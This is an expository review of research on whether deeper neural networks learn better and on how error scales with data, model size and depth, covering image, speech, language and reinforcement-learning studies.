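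Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. If they are spread over gaps of all sizes, a shallow network can classify many of them correctly by learning only the large gaps. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, a shallow network does barely better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in this case gradient descent also fails to train deeper networks, whatever their depth, if the pattern is fine enough.

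The reason is that an untrained network's output bends in relatively few places. After 20 rounds, the remaining pieces cover only 0.03 per cent of the line, so probably no bend falls inside any of them and the output is a straight line across each one. The positive and negative examples within a piece balance, so no small change to the weights reduces the error, and training gets no signal about how to adjust them.

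For a ten-layer network 100 units wide, the proof guarantees a 90 per cent chance of failure at about 40 rounds. By then the gaps are narrower than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, so this exact case could not arise in practice. But a similar effect appeared in experiments with only five rounds, two dimensions and 50,000 training points. When the negative examples were spread over all the gap sizes, a wide five-layer network made almost no errors, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. Accuracy dropped sharply as more negatives moved into the narrowest gaps.

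Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that this is true in general, so that gradient descent cannot train a deep network on any problem where shallow networks can do almost no better than guessing. In 2021, they and Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved a version of the conjecture, showing that under certain conditions, shallow networks can at least weakly approximate any function that gradient descent can teach to a deep network.

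The result also weakens parity as an argument for depth. If the label is the parity of an unknown group of bits, no smaller group carries any information about it, so a network has no simpler pattern to learn first. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that gradient descent gets almost no useful information on such problems when the group is large. A deep network can represent parity compactly, as Bengio and LeCun argued, but ordinary training will not find that network.

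The positive results hold despite the objection, because in all of them a shallow learner can begin to learn the target. In Dandi and colleagues' example, the two-layer network begins to learn at the same number of examples as the three-layer one. Their conditions on the target make this possible, and they note that the sign of a product of three hidden numbers, a target similar to parity, violates those conditions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's targets, each level contributes less to the output than the one below it, so the lower levels stand out. In the random hierarchy model, individual low-level pairs carry some information about the class.

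These theorems support a limited claim about depth. Where a shallow network can learn part of the target function, a deeper one may be able to learn the rest with far fewer examples, but extra layers do not help a learner that can find no initial signal in the data. In Dandi and colleagues' example, a two-layer network's error would level off between a million and a trillion examples, while a three-layer network's error would keep falling.

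### Do real data have layers?

The theory applies to photographs and text only if they have a layered structure, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect. Bengio and LeCun noted that children master simple concepts before abstract ones, and argued that people could learn concepts in any order if the concepts did not build on each other. This argument is plausible, but it is not based on measurements of the data.

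Zhu and colleagues' bus detectors did better with templates built from shared parts, which is some direct evence that buses in photographs seem to consist of reusable pieces. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked for the image patches that most strongly activated individual units in a deep network. Units in the lower layers responded to edges and corners, those in the middle to textures, and those near the top to things like dogs' faces. This shows that a layered description of photographs works well, but it is weaker evidence that the photographs themselves have levels, because any network with layers has to compute its features in stages.

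Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) generated artificial text from a grammar with several levels and calculated how far apart two symbols can be before a training set of a given size is too small to reveal any connection between them. That distance grows with the amount of data, so a model trained on more text can learn higher levels of the grammar. The theory also predicts how the learning curve should depend on the length of the passage the model can see at once. They found the predicted pattern in Shakespeare's plays and in Wikipedia articles.

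Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that on real problems, shallow networks often do well and deeper ones do better. Their theory predicts this if natural data have structure at every level, from coarse to fine. But we would also see it if deeper networks were simply easier to train well, even if the data had no hierarchy.

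## Recognising images: deeper networks gain more from 300 million photographs

For a long time it was hard to test whether depth helps on photographs, because with ordinary training, adding layers to a network that already had about twenty often made it worse. In 2015 a design called the residual network solved this problem, and two years later researchers at Google trained residual networks of three depths on 300 million photographs. The deepest network gained the most from the extra data, but it was also the largest, so its size rather than its depth may explain the gain.

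### Why extra layers used to hurt

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained plain stacks of convolutional layers on the standard ImageNet set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. An 18-layer network misclassified 27.94 per cent of held-out photographs, and a 34-layer network 28.54 per cent.

The 34-layer network also made more errors than the 18-layer one on the training photographs, so overfitting cannot explain its worse results. It could have matched the 18-layer network by copying those 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find a solution that good, even with three times as many training steps.

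The remedy was a shortcut, now called a residual connection, that carries the input x around a pair of layers and adds it to their output:

y = F(x) + x

Here F(x) is whatever the two layers compute. If the block works best by passing x on unchanged, training only has to push the layers' weights towards zero, which is much easier than getting nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. The shortcuts in this comparison have no parameters, so the plain and residual versions have the same depth, width and number of parameters.

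| Error on ImageNet | Plain | With residual connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error at 18 layers, but at 34 they reduced it by 3.5 points. Deeper residual networks did better still, with errors of 22.85 per cent at 50 layers, 21.75 at 101 and 21.43 at 152, although going from 101 to 152 layers reduced the error by only about 0.3 points.

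Researchers could now train very deep networks, but sometimes had too little data for them. A 110-layer residual network trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 had a test error of 6.43 per cent, while a 1,202-layer one had 7.93 per cent, although both fitted the training photographs about equally well. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting by the larger network, which had 19.4 million parameters.

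### Three hundred million noisy photographs

Networks kept growing after 2012, but researchers still trained most of them on about a million ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) asked what a few hundred times more data would do. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had chosen the labels using signals from web pages and users, and about 20 per cent were wrong. It sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The categories were also very uneven in size, with more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

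They trained a 101-layer residual network to predict these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for training on other tasks. This is called pre-training. For comparison, they pre-trained the same network on ImageNet.

The main test was object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked the objects. The score is average precision, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well a box must fit. Pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7 per cent. On the 2007 PASCAL challenge, a part model with hand-designed edge features had scored 33.7 per cent. The network scored 76.3 per cent after pre-training on ImageNet and 81.4 per cent after pre-training on JFT-300M.

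Sun and colleagues also pre-trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and had not levelled off at 300 million. The accuracy of Banko and Brill's word-choice classifiers rose in a similar way.

The larger collection also had far more categories than ImageNet, which might have explained the gain. To test this, Sun and colleagues compared two sets of 30 million JFT images. One contained only images with labels that matched ImageNet's categories, and the other covered all 18,291. The detectors scored 31.2 and 31.9 per cent respectively. The extra categories added less than a point, so the researchers concluded that the benefit came from the number of images.

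They then pre-trained networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers on both collections. Moving from ImageNet to JFT-300M raised the COCO score by 1.87 points with 50 layers and by 3 points with 152. This fits the part of Ng's chart where larger networks gain more from large datasets.

Sun and colleagues argued that their results underestimate the effect of data because they stopped training while the model was still improving. They had planned about ten passes through the 300 million images but stopped after four, which had taken two months on 50 graphics processors. The COCO score rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after four.

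That is probably right for the final score but less clear for the slope of the learning curve. Every subset also got four passes, so the network with 10 million images took only a thirtieth as many training steps as the one with 300 million. The test of label variety suggests this mattered a lot. Thirty million JFT images and four passes gave a score of at most 31.9, while 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 150 passes gave 34.5. ImageNet's cleaner labels may explain some of that gap, but the curve clearly reflects both the amount of data and the amount of training. If each network had trained until it stopped improving, the curve would probably have been flatter.

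### The plateau at 50 million Flickr photographs

In an earlier experiment, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues trained networks on about 99 million Flickr photographs (*Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, 2015). Nobody had labelled the photographs for this purpose, so the networks learned to predict words in their titles, captions and hashtags. Their predictions improved substantially as the number of photographs grew beyond a million, but levelled out after about 50 million.

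The network behind this curve had seven layers, and Joulin and colleagues suspected that their models had too little capacity for such varied data. Sun and colleagues thought this was the main reason, but added that Flickr photographs are less diverse than images from the whole web and have noisier labels.

The Flickr experiments also included a narrower, twelve-layer network with about 4 million parameters, compared with 15 million for the seven-layer one. When trained on ImageNet, the deeper network classified ImageNet photographs much more accurately, at 69.9 per cent to 53.6. When trained on Flickr, it was slightly less accurate, at 33.6 per cent to 34.9. Its lead on four other tests shrank from between 7 and 16 points with ImageNet training to between 0.6 and 2.4 with Flickr training. The two designs differ in more than size and depth, but this is some evidence that a deeper network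 with few parameters can run out of capacity before a shallower one with more.

Later work went well past the plateau. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) describes convolutional networks that were trained on billions of loosely labelled images and reached 85.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.2 per cent for Sun and colleagues. The paper attributes the difference to both more data and better network designs.

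### Was it depth or size?

Sun and colleagues' deeper networks also had more parameters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, list 25.6 million for the standard 50-layer network, 44.5 million for 101 layers and 60.2 million for 152. The 152-layer network might therefore have gained more from the extra images than the 50-layer one just because it had more than twice as many parameters.

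A clean test would compare networks of equal size but different depths on several amounts of data. On photographs, several of the studies here ran part of this test, but none ran all of it.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared the effects of depth and width in residual networks. On ImageNet, they widened the inner layers of a 50-layer network until it had 68.9 million parameters. The widened network ran faster than the 152-layer network and had a slightly lower error, 21.9 per cent against 22.16. On CIFAR-10, a wide 40-layer network with 8.9 million parameters had an error of 4.53 per cent. A thin network with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million parameters had an error of 4.92 per cent, or 4.64 when trained on smaller batches, and took about eight times as long to train. They concluded that the strength of residual networks comes mainly from the residual blocks and not from extreme depth.

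Depth mattered more among shallower networks. An 18-layer network widened to 45.6 million parameters had an ImageNet error of 25.6 per cent, while a 34-layer one with 48.6 million had an error of 24.5 per cent. These results suggest that depth helps up to a few dozen layers, after which adding width works about as well.

All of these networks trained on 1.3 million photographs or fewer, so they don't show whether depth matters more with 300 million. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained two residual networks for seven passes through JFT-300M, a set of that size. One had 50 layers of double width and the other had 152 layers of normal width. After further training on ImageNet, their accuracy there was almost equal, at 82.1 per cent for the 50-layer network and 81.9 for the 152-layer one. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the deeper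 network scored 90.2 per cent and the shallower one 89.2.

The wide network reached the same accuracy as the deep one but took about 40 per cent more computation. It also had more parameters, roughly 100 million compared with 60 million, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width.

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) found that larger networks also gain more from large datasets when much of their extra size comes from width. They trained residual networks with 50 to 152 layers, some of them three or four times the normal width, on 1.3 million, 14 million and 300 million images. Increasing only the data or only the network size sometimes lowered accuracy, so the two had to grow together. They also made 40 passes through the 300 million images instead of four. The largest network, with 928 million parameters, reached 81.3 per cent accuracy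 on ImageNet when trained on the smallest dataset, 85.4 per cent on the middle one and 87.5 per cent on the largest.

Sun and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that larger networks gain more from large datasets, but it only weakly supports the idea that depth is the reason. Even comparing networks with the same number of parameters cannot fully isolate depth, because the deeper network has to be narrower. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that such comparisons test whole configurations, not depth alone.

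### Fewer built-in assumptions

The amount of data also affects which network design works best. A convolutional network has an inductive bias that suits photographs, because it combines neighbouring pixels first and looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced, has much less of this bias. It cuts a photograph into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and treats them like the words of a sentence. Every layer can combine information from any two squares, however far apart, so the network has to learn from examples how the squares relate.

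Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers and residual networks on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images and on the full set of about 300 million. They then froze the features and fitted a linear classifier to a few ImageNet photographs per class. A small vision transformer did much worse than a 50-layer residual network that took about as much computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but it did better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal, and the residual networks levelled off sooner.

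The assumptions built into convolutional networks reduce estimation error, which matters most when data are scarce. With enough images, the transformer can learn similar patterns from the data, along with others that are harder for a convolutional network to represent. But the residual networks in this experiment had a fixed size, so their plateau may have come partly from a lack of capacity.

The accuracy ranking of vision transformers of different sizes also changed as the pre-training data grew. The table shows their accuracy on ImageNet after pre-training on each collection and further training on ImageNet.

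| Images used for pre-training | 12 layers, 86 million parameters | 24 layers, 307 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 86.3% |

The smaller network gained almost nothing from the last step, while the larger one gained another 1.1 points. The larger network gained a further 0.8 when it trained for 14 passes instead of seven. Both networks had made 90 passes through the 14 million images, so the last step again changed the amount of training as well as the data. The larger network is wider as well as deeper, so this comparison has the same problem as Sun and colleagues'.

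### Image models up to 2026

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also varied the depth and width of a small vision transformer separately. Adding layers to the initial eight helped most, with clear gains up to 64 layers, although the gains were already shrinking after 16. Adding width helped least. However, the researchers did not hold the number of parameters fixed.

*Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) describes a more careful search that compared network shapes requiring the same amount of computation. As the computing budget grew, the best size of the hidden layer inside each block grew fastest, with an exponent of about 0.6, followed by depth (0.45) and the width of the main layers (0.22). One of the resulting models has 27 layers. Even small departures from the predicted shape could noticeably reduce accuracy, so depth should grow with the budget, but only together with the rest of the network.

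More recent work also favours a balance between depth and width. *Falcon Perception* (2026) compares five shapes of a model that processes images and language together, each with about 300 million parameters. The score is the correlation between predictions and correct answers, where 100 would be perfect. The two best networks scored 54.0 with 42 layers of width 512 and 53.2 with 20 layers of width 768. A network with 54 layers of width 448 scored only 50.0.

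Some developers have stopped adding layers altogether. AIMv2, a family of image models, has 24 blocks at every size and grows only in width. *IRIS* (2026) compares it with other families to see how their layers represent the direction of edges. In most families, adding depth left this representation much the same at a given fraction of the way through the network. In AIMv2, adding width changed it. Depth and width therefore do not seem to be interchangeable, although AIMv2 is the only family in the comparison that grows in width alone. (Language models show a similar limit to depth: Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found that one with 64 layers did worse than one of similar size with 32.)

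### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

Stronger evidence for depth comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and seeing what happens. Networks that control simulated bodies from measurements such as joint positions usually have only two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*.

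Their agents had to reach commanded goals without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. They used an existing method called contrastive reinforcement learning. One network turns the agent's situation and a possible action into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for a goal. Training makes the two lists more similar if the agent reached that goal later in the same run, and less similar if the goal comes from a different run. A third network, the actor, learns to choose actions that make the first list similar to the list for the commanded goal. As with word choice, the agent's own history supplies the labels.

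To train such deep networks, Wang and colleagues put a residual connection around every four layers. They also rescaled the signals in each layer to keep them in a stable range, and used a smooth nonlinear function instead of one that cuts off sharply at zero. Removing the rescaling or using the sharper function clearly worsened the results.

The networks were tested on ten tasks involving a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

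| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Scores improved on all ten tasks, by factors ranging from 1.8 to more than 1,000. The largest factors mean little because they start from scores close to zero, but behaviour did improve. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target with four layers, but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, a network with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly.

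Scores in the U-shaped maze were still improving at 1,024 layers. The actor's training became unstable at that depth, so Wang and colleagues gave the actor 512 layers and used 1,024 only for the other two networks. Training took 134 hours, compared with about three hours for four layers.

The number of parameters cannot explain these gains. Wang and colleagues compared two networks on three tasks, and the one with eight layers of 256 units beat the one with four layers of 2,048 units on all three. By their count, the wide network had about 35 million parameters, while even a network with 32 layers of 256 units had only about 2 million. The comparison of wide and deep image networks showed no comparable advantage for depth, perhaps because those networks all had at least 16 layers, whereas the usual baseline here has four.

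Better data might still explain the gains, since an agent that moves well sees more of its surroundings. To test this, Wang and colleagues used one network, the collector, to gather all the experience, and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one on all three tasks they tried. When the collector was shallow, both learners did badly. Depth therefore helped both by producing better data and by making better use of it, but a deep network could not make up for poor data.

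The benefit of depth also depended on the learning method. Three standard methods that learn by estimating future rewards gained nothing from more than four layers, or got worse. When contrastive learning trained on a fixed set of recorded experience, going from four to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and slightly improved it in the third. This is puzzling, because the learners in the collector experiment did not gather their own data either. One difference is that the collector was still learning, so the experience they trained on kept changing.

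## Speech, translation and images: networks of fixed size level off too

In Ng's chart, small and medium-sized neural networks level off as the classical learners do, but at higher performance. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu tested this on speech, translation, language modelling and photographs, using about 50 years of processor time. Networks of a fixed size did level off, but the plateau mostly disappeared when the team enlarged the networks along with the data. In their tests, deeper language models were slightly worse than shallower ones and improved with data at the same rate.

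### One curve made from many networks

For each field, the team took one or two leading network designs and a large training set. They shuffled the set and drew samples, each roughly twice the size of the last (such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the whole), until the largest was hundreds of times the smallest. They also removed the penalties that keep weights small, so that a network's size would be the main limit on what it could fit.

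The researchers trained networks of many sizes on the smallest sample and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. For each larger sample, they guessed how much larger the network should be, trained several candidates and again kept the best. Each point on the resulting curve may come from a different network. The curve therefore describes a learner whose capacity grows with the data, although the researchers had to choose the larger sizes themselves.

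The speech results show most clearly how single networks of fixed size differ from the trend of the best networks. The training set held 11,940 hours of recordings, and the error was the share of characters that the network got wrong when transcribing speech. The network, Deep Speech 2, has two convolutional layers followed by four recurrent layers, which read a recording step by step and carry a summary of the earlier steps forward. A version with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A version with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer.

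All three versions have the same number of layers and differ only in the number of units in the recurrent layers. The extra width was enough to move the plateau.

In translation, the team trained networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters on up to 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences. A power law with a floor fitted both learning curves to within 0.6 per cent. Above the floors, error fell with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. The curve made from the best network at each size has an exponent of only 0.128, which looks odd, since picking the best network should give faster improvement. Part of the explanation is that the team fitted this curve without a floor, which makes any curve that has one look shallower. Translation almost certainly has a floor, because most sentences have several good translations and the test accepts only one.

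On the largest samples, even the enlarged networks' error began to drift above the power law. When this happened to the language models, the team searched more thoroughly for good training settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. So a plateau can also come from poor training rather than too little capacity, as Bottou and Bousquet's argument about computation would suggest. In the four fields, the team never reached a floor that a larger, well-trained network could not lower, though they saw one on toy problems.

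### What it costs to halve the error

The table lists the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured and how much more data it would take to halve the error, calculated with the same formula as for the kernels. The last column comes from a second power law, which they fitted to the size of the best network at each sample size.

| Task | What counts as error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it | Growth in parameters for ten times the data |
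| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying photographs | First guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times | 3.7 times |
| Speech recognition | Characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times | No estimate |
| Translation | Word pieces wrong | 0.128 | 225 times | No estimate |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times | 6.0 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 39,000 times | 4.9 times |

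The networks had to grow, but more slowly than the data, as Banko and Brill's word-choice learners did. Hestness and colleagues estimate that the amount Winnow and the memory-based learner stored grew as the 0.72 power of the data, and that the size of the best two-layer word model grew as the 0.69 power. The classical learners grew at about the same rate as the networks, but they did so by themselves, while researchers had to enlarge the networks.

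The rows are not fully comparable, because the measure of error affects the exponent. If an image network may make five guesses instead of one, its exponent rises from 0.309 to 0.488, and halving the error takes about 4 times as much data instead of 9. The networks and photographs are the same in both cases. (With fewer than about 25 photographs per class, the formula does not apply at all, because the networks did little better than guess.)

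Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is even less like a count of mistakes. Lowering cross-entropy from 4 to 2 means raising a typical p from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

The largest training set for the word models was 40 per cent of a collection of about a billion words. Halving the error from there would take 39,000 times as much data (calculated from the unrounded exponent, 0.0656), or roughly 16 trillion words. Even that might not be enough, because the next word is often uncertain, as it is after "She opened the". The cross-entropy therefore has a minimum well above zero, and half its present value may be below that minimum.

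The exponent is also doubtful for this reason. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the irreducible part of the loss can easily understate an exponent by a factor of more than two. If the word models' true exponent were 0.13, halving the reducible part of the loss would take about 200 times as much data, which is still a large increase but far less than the forecast of 39,000 times.

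### Four layers instead of two

The word models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks designed to retain information over many steps. Hestness and colleagues tried them with two layers and with four, choosing the best width for each sample. The four-layer networks were about 1.5 per cent less accurate, and the two curves had almost exactly the same exponent. The four-layer networks also made poorer use of their parameters, since they had to grow sixfold for every tenfold increase in data, compared with 4.9 times for the two-layer networks.

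Other changes also had little effect on the slope. A rather different recurrent design gave a nearly identical curve. Training the character models with another method, called Adam, lowered their error by about 5 per cent but moved the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs, including deeper ones, shift a learning curve down without necessarily making it steeper, and wrote that they had not yet found anything that changed the exponent.

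This result counts against the idea that networks keep improving because they can have more layers, but it is narrow. It compares only two layers with four, and both networks are already deep in another sense. The team trained the word models on stretches of 80 words, so information about the first word could pass through the same layer dozens of times before it affected a prediction. Four layers may also have been harder to train than two, just as He and colleagues found that plain image networks became harder to train with more layers. And if the floor hides most of the slope, it could also hide a difference in slope between the two networks.

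The image results cannot settle the question, because the team varied both the number of layers (from 10 to 200) and the width, and kept whichever network did best.

### Later tests of depth

Exponents sometimes grow with the size of a network. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, compared a smaller and a larger network from each of three families of image networks, trained on up to 300 million photographs, and found that the larger one had the larger exponent in every family. The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, since the larger residual network had twice as many layers but was also three times as wide. In language models with between 17 million and a billion parameters, the exponent was close to one third and, if anything, shrank slightly with size.

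In a cleaner test from physics, Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, simulated magnetic patterns in a thin crystal and trained networks to estimate, from a picture of each pattern, three quantities that had produced it. They used between 224 and 114,688 pictures and averaged over 20 separately trained networks for each setting. With 16 units per layer, networks with one or two hidden layers had smaller scaling exponents than networks with three, four or five, and the exponent hardly changed beyond three layers.

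Network size can hardly explain this. The reported parameter counts imply that each picture has roughly 20,000 pixels, so a network with 16 units per layer has about 320,000 weights between the picture and its first layer. Each further layer adds only 272 parameters. Few other experiments come this close to changing depth alone.

But width also made the curve steeper. In three-layer networks, widening each layer from 4 units to 512 raised the exponent for one of the three quantities from about 0.8 to 1.8. Čadež and Kim varied the depth only in very narrow networks, 16 units wide, so extra layers might have less effect in wider ones. Their results also stopped following power laws above about 28,000 pictures, in one case probably because the errors had become as small as the computer's rounding errors.

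### Depth without capacity

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks in which depth adds no capacity. Each layer of a deep linear network takes weighted sums with no nonlinear step, so the output is a weighted sum of the network's inputs however many layers there are. Any benefit of depth must therefore come from how training proceeds.

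The number p plays the same part as β in Bordelon and colleagues' model, so tasks with p below 1 are the hard ones. For L layers, the error after training time t falls as

t^(−pL/(1 + p(L−1))) if p is less than 1

t^(−p) if p is greater than 1

With two layers, the first line is the formula Bordelon and colleagues found for feature learning on hard tasks. If p = 0.4, halving the error multiplies the training time by 5.7 with one layer, 3.4 with two, 2.6 with four and 2.2 with ten. Adding more layers never brings the factor below 2. On an easy task, extra layers don't change the exponent.

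The speed-up comes from the feedback that Bordelon and colleagues described, in which growing weights make learning faster on hard tasks. Extra layers strengthen this feedback because the size of each layer's training steps depends on the weights in all the other layers.

Deep networks can be slow to start learning. If the initial weights are small, with a typical scale s, a two-layer network takes a time of about ln(1/s) to start, and a network with L ≥ 3 layers takes about s^(−(L−2)). For s = 0.1, that is about 2 units of time with two layers and 1,000 with five. The exponents above apply only after this delay. Initial weights of ordinary size avoid the delay, but a deeper network then shows a clear advantage only on data with many more dimensions.

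Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan had earlier predicted that depth would not change the exponent. Watanabe and colleagues point out that this analysis applied a relation derived for two layers to deeper networks. In their own experiments, deeper linear networks improved faster on a task built from CIFAR-5m images, for which p was about 0.48. Ordinary nonlinear networks showed a similar but less distinct pattern. Deeper ones reached a lower error late in training on a hard artificial task but had no consistent advantage on an easy one.

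These exponents describe training time with unlimited data. They apply to learning curves only if the network sees each example once, as in Bordelon and colleagues' model. Hestness and colleagues did not train their networks this way, so the two results do not conflict.

### Does the data set the slope?

Researchers also disagree about why error follows a power law in the first place. Many of them trace it to the data. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, give a version that leads to the same exponent as the long tail of rare situations described by Novikov. If a task consists of separate patterns, and the k-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), then a learner with D examples has met the patterns down to about rank D^(1/α), and its error is proportional to

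D^(−(α−1)/α)

If a learner must see each pattern fifty times instead of once, the constant in the formula changes but the exponent does not. The network's design affects only how many patterns a network of a given size can hold, and does not appear in the formula.

On this account, the speech exponent of 0.299 corresponds to α = 1.43, and the word models' 0.066 to α = 1.07, a tail so long that new patterns never become scarce. But the account fits the measured network sizes less well. Zou and colleagues assume that the number of patterns a network can hold grows no faster than its parameters. Word models would then have to grow at least as fast as D^0.93, but the best ones grew as D^0.69. For photographs, the required exponent is at least 0.69 and the measured one is 0.57. Real networks probably share parameters between patterns, as Zhu and colleagues' part models shared templates, so the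 patterns are less separate than the theory requires.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, reach a similar conclusion from kernel regression. In their analysis, the exponent depends on how smooth the target is and how quickly the data's variance falls off from one direction to the next. They extend this to transformers, the network design behind current language models, but only by assuming that training roughly preserves the shape of that fall-off. If feature learning changes the shape, they expect the exponent to change too.

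The most direct evidence for the data's role comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who predicted exponents from measurements of text. As in Cagnetta and Wyart's earlier work on artificial grammars, a model trained on more text can use words further back. The correlation between words weakens with their distance n, roughly as n^(−β), and has to exceed the chance correlations of about 1/√P in a sample of P words, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Seeing further back makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Putting the two together, the removable part of the loss falls as

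P^(−γ/(2β))

In a collection of simple stories, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Small transformers of two designs, trained from scratch on the stories, had learning curves that matched the first prediction, and those trained on the articles matched the second. The researchers did not have to tune the formula to the curves. However, γ is not wholly independent of learning, because they estimated it from the losses of trained models. They checked that quite different kinds of models gave the same value.

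Cagnetta and colleagues still leave a role for depth. Their formula holds only if a model quickly learns to use all the words within reach. They expect kernel methods, shallow networks and tables of word sequences to fail at this and to have much smaller exponents. They base this on artificial grammars and did not train shallow networks on real text. They suggest that, among deep networks, the design may change only the constant. This would fit the Baidu team's result and Čadež and Kim's, where the gain stopped at about three layers.

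### Or do generic mechanisms?

Error can follow a power law even when the data has no long tail of rare cases. In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues work out how accurately one can estimate the chance of heads by tossing a fair coin, where neither outcome is rare. The estimate is off by about 4 percentage points after 100 tosses and 0.4 after 10,000, a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

Barkeshli and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in transformers. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The data had no power laws in them, yet the learning curves followed one, with an average exponent of 0.75. A power law fitted the curves 50 to 100 times better than an exponential did. This is compatible with Novikov's result that error falls exponentially when all situations are equally common.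 Novikov's learner needs to meet a situation only once, whereas the transformer has to estimate probabilities, and its estimates improve gradually.

They then trained transformers on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it, ending with text generated from a table of word pairs. The data exponent stayed at about 0.5 throughout. This is evidence against the idea that the complexity of language sets the slope. But the slope was clearly different on the random network, so the data must have some influence.

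Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive a particular exponent from the last step of a language model. The model gives every possible next word a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When one word is nearly certain, the right probabilities require large differences between scores. Write s for the scale of the scores. The loss is then proportional to 1/s, and the push that training gives to s is proportional to 1/s². Under that push s grows as the cube root of training time, so the loss falls as

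t^(−1/3)

and halving it takes eight times as long. The argument uses almost nothing about the data except that the right answers are close to certain. When they are not, the loss in Liu and colleagues' small test networks fell almost exponentially.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, build a general position on this. They argue that the loss of a large, well-trained language model has the form

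loss = A / (data)^(1/3) + B / width + C / depth + irreducible loss

and that the data and the design of the network change A, B and C but not the exponents. The width term has its origin in Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, who attribute it to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. The depth term assumes that successive layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. When *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) left the exponents free in a fit to 203 data points, they came out at 1.01 for depth and 0.30 for data.

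For a network of fixed size, the last three terms of the formula add up to the error at which it levels off. Adding layers, like adding width, would lower that error but would not change the slope before that point. This agrees with Hestness and colleagues' conclusion about depth and adds a mechanism. It is hard to reconcile with Watanabe and colleagues' theorem, but that theorem covers networks without a softmax and uses a different measure of error.

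Liu and Gore suggest that both sides may be right, but at different stages of training. Early on, a language model spreads its probability over many words, and its exponent depends on the statistics of the text, as in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments. Later, as its predictions become confident, softmax has the main influence on the exponent, which moves towards one third.

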